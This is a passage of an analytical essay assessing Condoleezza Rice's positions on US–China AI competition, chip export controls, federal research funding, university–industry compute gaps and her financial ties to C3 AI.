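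The investigators used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as case studies. Airbnb's customer support assistant, which runs on a customized version of Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Three cases are too few to show how common the use of Chinese models is, and the committees call them illustrative.

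"The United States has seen this movie before," the two chairmen write in their foreword, referring, as Rice does, to Huawei. The comparison is only partly convincing. Rural phone companies that had bought Huawei's equipment needed years and a great deal of public money to replace it. Airbnb runs its copy of Qwen with service providers based in the United States, and Bot Mutiny reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Switching to an American model of the same quality and price would mean redoing their customization and testing, which is a much smaller job. The committees are more convincing when they warn that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. Running a model on a company's own servers doesn't solve that problem.

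Rice and the committees agree that the remedy is a better American product. The committees' first recommendations are to build an American alternative, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. Zegart has also argued for more open research. But a company that spends billions on a model has good reason to sell access to it instead of giving it away, and Rice hasn't explained who would pay for an American model cheap enough to win in poorer countries.

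Open models are also dangerous because, as Mallaby points out, users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the model back. When Anthropic found that someone was using Claude in a cyberattack in Mexico, it shut off their access, which it could not have done with a downloaded model. An American open model would carry the same risk, so Rice's case for diffusion is stronger for models that American companies can still switch off.

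### Should the chip controls be tighter?

The best argument for tighter controls is that China is falling further behind in chips even while its models stay close. McGuire estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce at most about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and under Huawei's own plans it will be 17 times worse in two years. The computing power needed to train a leading model keeps growing, and McGuire thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough to train one, assuming the United States doesn't supply it. Chinese developers say a lack of computing power is holding them back.

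McGuire also concedes that the controls have gaps, which he sees as a reason to tighten them. When he spoke, a Chinese company could legally train its models on American cloud services. Smugglers also move chips despite the controls. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* quotes the chairman of the House China committee on a $2.5 billion smuggling case, which would be the largest export control violation in US history.

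Opponents reply that controls push China to do without American technology. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued within days of R1's release that scarcity was leading Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*, Huang says Huawei is flourishing in Nvidia's absence and exporting its technology around the world. If he is right, the controls are working against the diffusion Rice wants.

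Huang has a commercial interest in chip sales, and his claims about supply are hard to reconcile with the Chinese developers' complaints. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's CEO Jensen Huang Draws a Hard Line on China* that even Huang accepts China should not have Nvidia's most advanced chips. The remaining dispute is narrower and concerns chips a generation or so behind the best.

Mallaby, who supported the controls in 2022, objects for a different reason. He thinks they made Washington miss a chance to work with Beijing on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire doubts the chance existed, because Chinese officials see arms control as a trick that helped America defeat the Soviet Union.

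The U.S. government has not followed either side consistently. According to McGuire, the Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and in December agreed to let China buy the much stronger H200. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their China sales in return for export licenses. Jennifer Lind, a Dartmouth political scientist, told Fortune (2025) that deciding what to ban on political grounds was "ruinous for a functioning export control regime."

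The evidence for keeping the best chips from China looks stronger now than it did just after DeepSeek's release, mainly because the hardware gap has widened. The evidence that chip controls alone will produce a long lead is weaker, since they don't address distillation and, as McGuire described them, still let Chinese developers use the chips through the cloud. Rice's view that export controls are only good for a little while fits both findings. If she is right, it makes little sense to let Chinese developers rent the same chips from American companies in the meantime.

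## What she asks of government, companies and universities

If export controls only buy time, the United States has to use that time to stay ahead, and Rice's plan for this starts with university research. She defends a division of labor in which the federal government pays for fundamental research, universities carry it out, and companies turn some of the results into products. She sees the government's cuts to research funding as one threat to this arrangement and companies' lead in AI as another, since no university can match their computers and salaries.

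### Vannevar Bush's plan

Vannevar Bush ran the US government's scientific research effort during World War II. In 1945 he gave President Truman a report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which argued that the government should keep paying for research in peacetime and let scientists choose the questions. Congress created the National Science Foundation five years later. Rice called the plan "absolutely brilliant" at the Senate launch of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review in February 2025, according to excerpts the review published. She said many of the ideas would fail but some would lead to whole new industries.

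She thinks companies can't do this work because they have to report earnings every quarter. Her favorite example is neural networks, programs that are loosely modeled on brain cells and underlie today's AI. She said in August 2025 on GoodFellows, a Hoover Institution podcast, that research from the 1960s went unused for years until there was enough computing power.

The example mostly holds up. Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network at a Cornell laboratory in the 1950s with Navy money, and the field later went through long periods with little funding. But some of the work was useful sooner, and some came from a company, as when Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had neural networks reading handwritten checks in the 1990s. The result that won over most of the field came from the University of Toronto in 2012, so American companies profited from research that Canadian taxpayers had helped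 to fund. Chinese companies can profit from American research in the same way. A country's lasting advantage probably comes more from the people it trains and persuades to stay than from the papers, which anyone can read.

Rice is careless with some of her other examples. In the GoodFellows transcript, she credits Stanford with the transistor and the double helix, but the transistor came from Bell Labs and the double helix from Cambridge, though the transcript may have garbled her list. She says Bell Labs was once "a kind of plan B," until AT&T lost the monopoly that funded it and the scientists "fled to universities where they won multiple Nobels." One of them, Steven Chu, moved to Stanford in 1987 and won the prize ten years later, but for work he did at Bell Labs. So a company can do fundamental research if it is rich and secure enough, as the largest AI companies may now be.

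The historian Niall Ferguson told Rice on the podcast that Bush would be amazed at how much research companies now do, and that the first quantum computer would more likely be at Google than at Stanford. He may be right about the computer, but Rice has in mind the kind of history behind Google's quantum circuits, which build on experiments done at Berkeley in the 1980s. Those experiments won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, and two of the three winners later worked for Google.

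The foreword to the 2026 edition of SETR describes government, the private sector and academia as three pillars of American innovation. It says that universities and national laboratories are the only institutions that work on the frontiers of knowledge without regard for profit. "Only" is too strong, because Bell Labs, a corporate laboratory, also did such work. SETR's claim that private investors naturally prefer research that pays off soon is better supported.

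### The cuts, and what Congress did about them

Rice agrees with much of the conservative criticism of universities. She said on GoodFellows that they "have a lot to atone for," because they enforced an orthodoxy of opinion and mostly hired people who shared it. The Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report* quotes her saying that elite universities "drifted from our central mission." But she objected when the Trump administration, partly to force changes on campus, began withholding research money. In July 2025 she told Big Technology that "we don't have a Plan B" if the country crushes university research. A month later she added that America was cutting research just as China was pushing the technological frontier.

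For the 2026 fiscal year, the administration asked Congress to cut the NSF from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, from about $47 billion to $27.5 billion. Congress instead gave the NSF $8.75 billion, a cut of about 3 percent, and the NIH about $48.7 billion, a small increase.

The collapse Rice feared did not happen in the 2026 budget, but the agencies harmed research in other ways. The NSF canceled more than 1,500 grants in 2025, and the NIH began paying more of its grants in full upfront, which left less money for new ones. Rice agreed with her host on the Stanford Engineering podcast that even a six-month break could devastate a line of research.

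Rice worried about research funding before Donald Trump returned to office. In July 2024 she told the Aspen Security Forum that money for fundamental research was falling everywhere except at the NIH, which was spared because baby boomers were determined to do something about "that 100% death rate." The SETR foreword reports that federal research and development spending fell from 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.66 percent in 2016. The comparison exaggerates the decline a little because 1964 was near the height of the space race. The 2016 figure is also ten years old.

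The foreword also projects that China will overtake the United States in basic research spending by the end of the decade. The projection extends the trend from 2012 to 2024 and leaves out the administration's proposed cuts, which would have made the date earlier.

The economist John Cochrane, a regular on GoodFellows, thinks the research funding system needs reform as well as money. He complained that scientists now fill out a hundred times more paperwork than in the 1950s and are older when they get their first grants, and that a single bureaucracy is bad at finding research that upsets established people. He wants more sources of funding, including billionaires. Even so, he said nothing matters more for long-term growth than fundamental research.

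Rice agreed with most of this. She said agencies are afraid of risk and that tenure rewards "coloring within the lines." Universities add a percentage to their grants for buildings and administration, known as indirect costs. Rice, a former provost, offered to give back 11 percentage points of it in return for less reporting, which would lower Stanford's rate from about 54 percent to about 43 percent. The NIH tried to cap the rate at 15 percent in February 2025, but the courts blocked it.

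### The gap in computers and pay

Rice told the Aspen audience in 2024 that no combination of universities could do what Microsoft does, because they lack the computing power. According to the SETR foreword, Princeton planned that year to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips for about $9 million, while Meta planned to have bought 350,000 of them by year's end for about $10 billion.

The gap has almost certainly grown since then. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, about 93 percent of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The NSF's annual budget equals about one week of those data center sales.

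The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had agreed to pay a new hire, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral program, about $250 million over four years. By comparison, an NSF graduate fellowship pays $37,000 a year. Few researchers get offers like Meta's, but according to the foreword, more than 70 percent of new AI PhDs from American universities took industry jobs in 2022, leaving fewer people to teach the next generation.

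The foreword warns that commercial interests will skew research, and that outsiders will find it harder to analyze the weaknesses and risks of AI systems just as this becomes more important. The second problem should especially worry Rice, because her case for democratic leadership depends on outside scrutiny, and university scientists are among the few outsiders who could find a flaw in a model before it hurts anyone.

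But universities don't need to match Meta to be useful. The foreword warns against "frontier bias," the mistaken belief that only the most advanced technology can be transformative. A small laboratory can learn a lot from an open-weight model that someone else paid to train. The best of those models are Chinese, though, which is a problem for Rice.

### Her remedies

Rice has suggested several ways to close the gap, none of them in detail. In 2024 she said the national laboratories might help give noncommercial users large amounts of compute. This idea has made the most progress. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for a machine with 100,000 advanced chips at Argonne National Laboratory. The NSF also runs a pilot program, the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time, some of it donated by companies.

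She also wants companies to fund more campus research and to exchange staff with universities for limited periods. Stanford helped pioneer building companies on laboratory inventions, and she told Stanford Engineering that the flow may now have to run partly in reverse, from companies to the university. Companies pay so much more, though, that professors who go to one for a year may not come back.

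Company funding has its own drawbacks. Allison Okamura, a Stanford roboticist who works on SETR, said at the Senate launch that industry grants often last only about a year, so she starts thinking about the next one as soon as she gets one. They are a poor substitute for the long-term funding that Rice praises in the neural network story. Scientists could also find it awkward to criticize a company that lends them computers. Rice said on GoodFellows that she understands concerns about conflicts of interest but thinks universities are too cautious about working with industry.

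In the same conversation, she said the assault on federal funding might push universities to find new models that "ultimately may improve the entire system." This weakens her warning a little, because she can imagine a Plan B emerging from the crisis even if there is none now.

Rice speaks only briefly about immigration. She told Stanford Engineering that the country should keep training PhDs and bringing in the best students, and that this has "immigration aspects." Others involved in the same events have argued this more forcefully. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said at Aspen that China produces the most AI researchers and that half of them work in the United States. Herbert Lin, SETR's editor, said at the Senate launch that America trains foreign PhDs and then goes out of its way "to kick them out." In September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which universities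 and companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Rice didn't mention the fee on the podcast released two months later.

### Picking winners, and the Intel stake

Rice thinks the government is bad at choosing technologies. At Aspen she told a story about William Perry, who ran the Pentagon's research under President Carter and later became secretary of defense. By her account, when Perry was asked about the personal computer at a 1978 hearing, he said he didn't see why anybody would ever want one. Rice called him one of the smartest people she knows, and her point was that if he couldn't see it coming, no official should be deciding where technology goes.

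Perry's record also supports the opposite lesson, because in the same job he championed stealth aircraft, which became one of the Pentagon's great successes. The SETR foreword lists GPS among the benefits of federal research money, and the military developed GPS to meet its own needs. The government seems to choose well when it is the customer and knows what it wants, but it has less idea what the public will buy.

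At Aspen, Rice called herself a "dyed in the wool capitalist" but said she didn't want "just commercial incentives" to push AI. These positions are fairly consistent, since the government can fund science without choosing which company should succeed, and universities can then pursue questions that no company would pay for. But this approach gives the public little influence over AI if universities can't afford to work on the most capable systems. Rice relies partly on the character of the people who run the companies, whom she described to Stanford Engineering as "good citizens."

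The federal stake in Intel is harder to reconcile with her principle. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, roughly the NSF's annual budget. Most of the money came from CHIPS and Science Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

Rice called the deal "a kind of new" concept on the Stanford podcast, without praising it or objecting. Some of her Hoover colleagues have been blunter about the administration's economic policy. According to the *Hoover Daily Report*, David Henderson compared the new industrial policy to efforts by communist China. Cochrane complained of "state capitalism" on GoodFellows ten days before the Intel deal.

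The government can argue for the stake on national security grounds, because Intel is the only American company that makes advanced processors at home and a war over Taiwan could cut off the main foreign supply. But it has picked a company, and it now owns part of a business whose competitors need the government's export licenses. If Rice accepts the stake as a security exception, she needs to say where such exceptions end, because nearly everything in AI now has some bearing on security.

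She also said on the podcast that Washington would start asking technology companies to invest more in the American economy, but should not ask them to be "arms of the US government." A company may find it hard to tell these two requests apart when the same officials control its licenses and contracts.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested that principle. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's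 ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

Searches turned up no comment from Rice on the dispute, and her principle alone doesn't settle it. If companies are not arms of the government, Anthropic should be free to refuse some kinds of work, and the Pentagon should be free to buy from someone else. Labeling the company a security risk goes well beyond buying elsewhere. But someone who trusts elected institutions as much as Rice does might say that those institutions, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

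### Her own interests

Rice had a direct financial interest in the AI industry when she made these statements. She joined the board of C3 AI, which sells AI software to companies and government agencies, in December 2009, according to InsiderTrades' *Condoleezza Rice net worth and biography*. In 2025 the Air Force raised the ceiling on one of its contracts with the company to $450 million.

She has since left C3 AI's board. The company's *Proxy Statement* (2026) said in August that she would not stand for another term and that her service would end at the annual meeting on October 26. Lincoln (2026) reported in *C3.ai Shareholders Approve Directors, Pay, Auditor and Equity Plan at Annual Meeting* that shareholders elected three other directors at that meeting. Rice's biography from the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) predates her departure.

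C3 AI paid its outside directors in stock options instead of cash. Rice's options for the fiscal year that ended in April 2026 were worth $349,989 when the company granted them, though her profit from them depends on the share price. In August 2026 she held about 75,000 shares and options to buy another 519,000, together less than 1 percent of the company.

C3 AI and Hoover have other links. C3 AI's *Board of Directors* page describes the company's founder and chief executive, Thomas Siebel, as "a director of the Hoover Institution," which presumably means a member of its board of overseers. Rice also appeared on C3 AI's podcast in *How Tech's Acceleration Impacts Geopolitics and National Security* (2021), whose topics included the importance of partnerships between government and the technology industry.

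Her official biography also lists her as a board member of the investment firm Makena Capital Management and a former board member of Dropbox and Hewlett-Packard. She is a founding partner of Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, which advises senior executives of major companies on strategy and on expanding in emerging markets. The biography doesn't name the firm's clients, so an outsider can't tell whether any of them build AI.

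Stanford, Rice's employer, has a larger stake in her recommendations on research. It receives about $2 billion a year in outside research funding, most of it federal, and runs the SLAC national laboratory for the Department of Energy. Protecting university grants, using the national laboratories and bringing company money to campus, as she recommends, would all help Stanford.

These ties don't make her arguments wrong. A rule that slowed AI sales could have cost her money, so her seat on C3 AI's board is a reason to check her case for light-touch regulation with some care. The seat has little to do with her case for fundamental research, which would help C3 AI only indirectly. Cochrane accepts the value of such research, though he criticizes the universities that do it. Audiences should still know about such ties. Neither the speaker list for the 2024 Aspen panel nor the host's introduction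 on the Stanford podcast mentioned that she was a director of an AI company.
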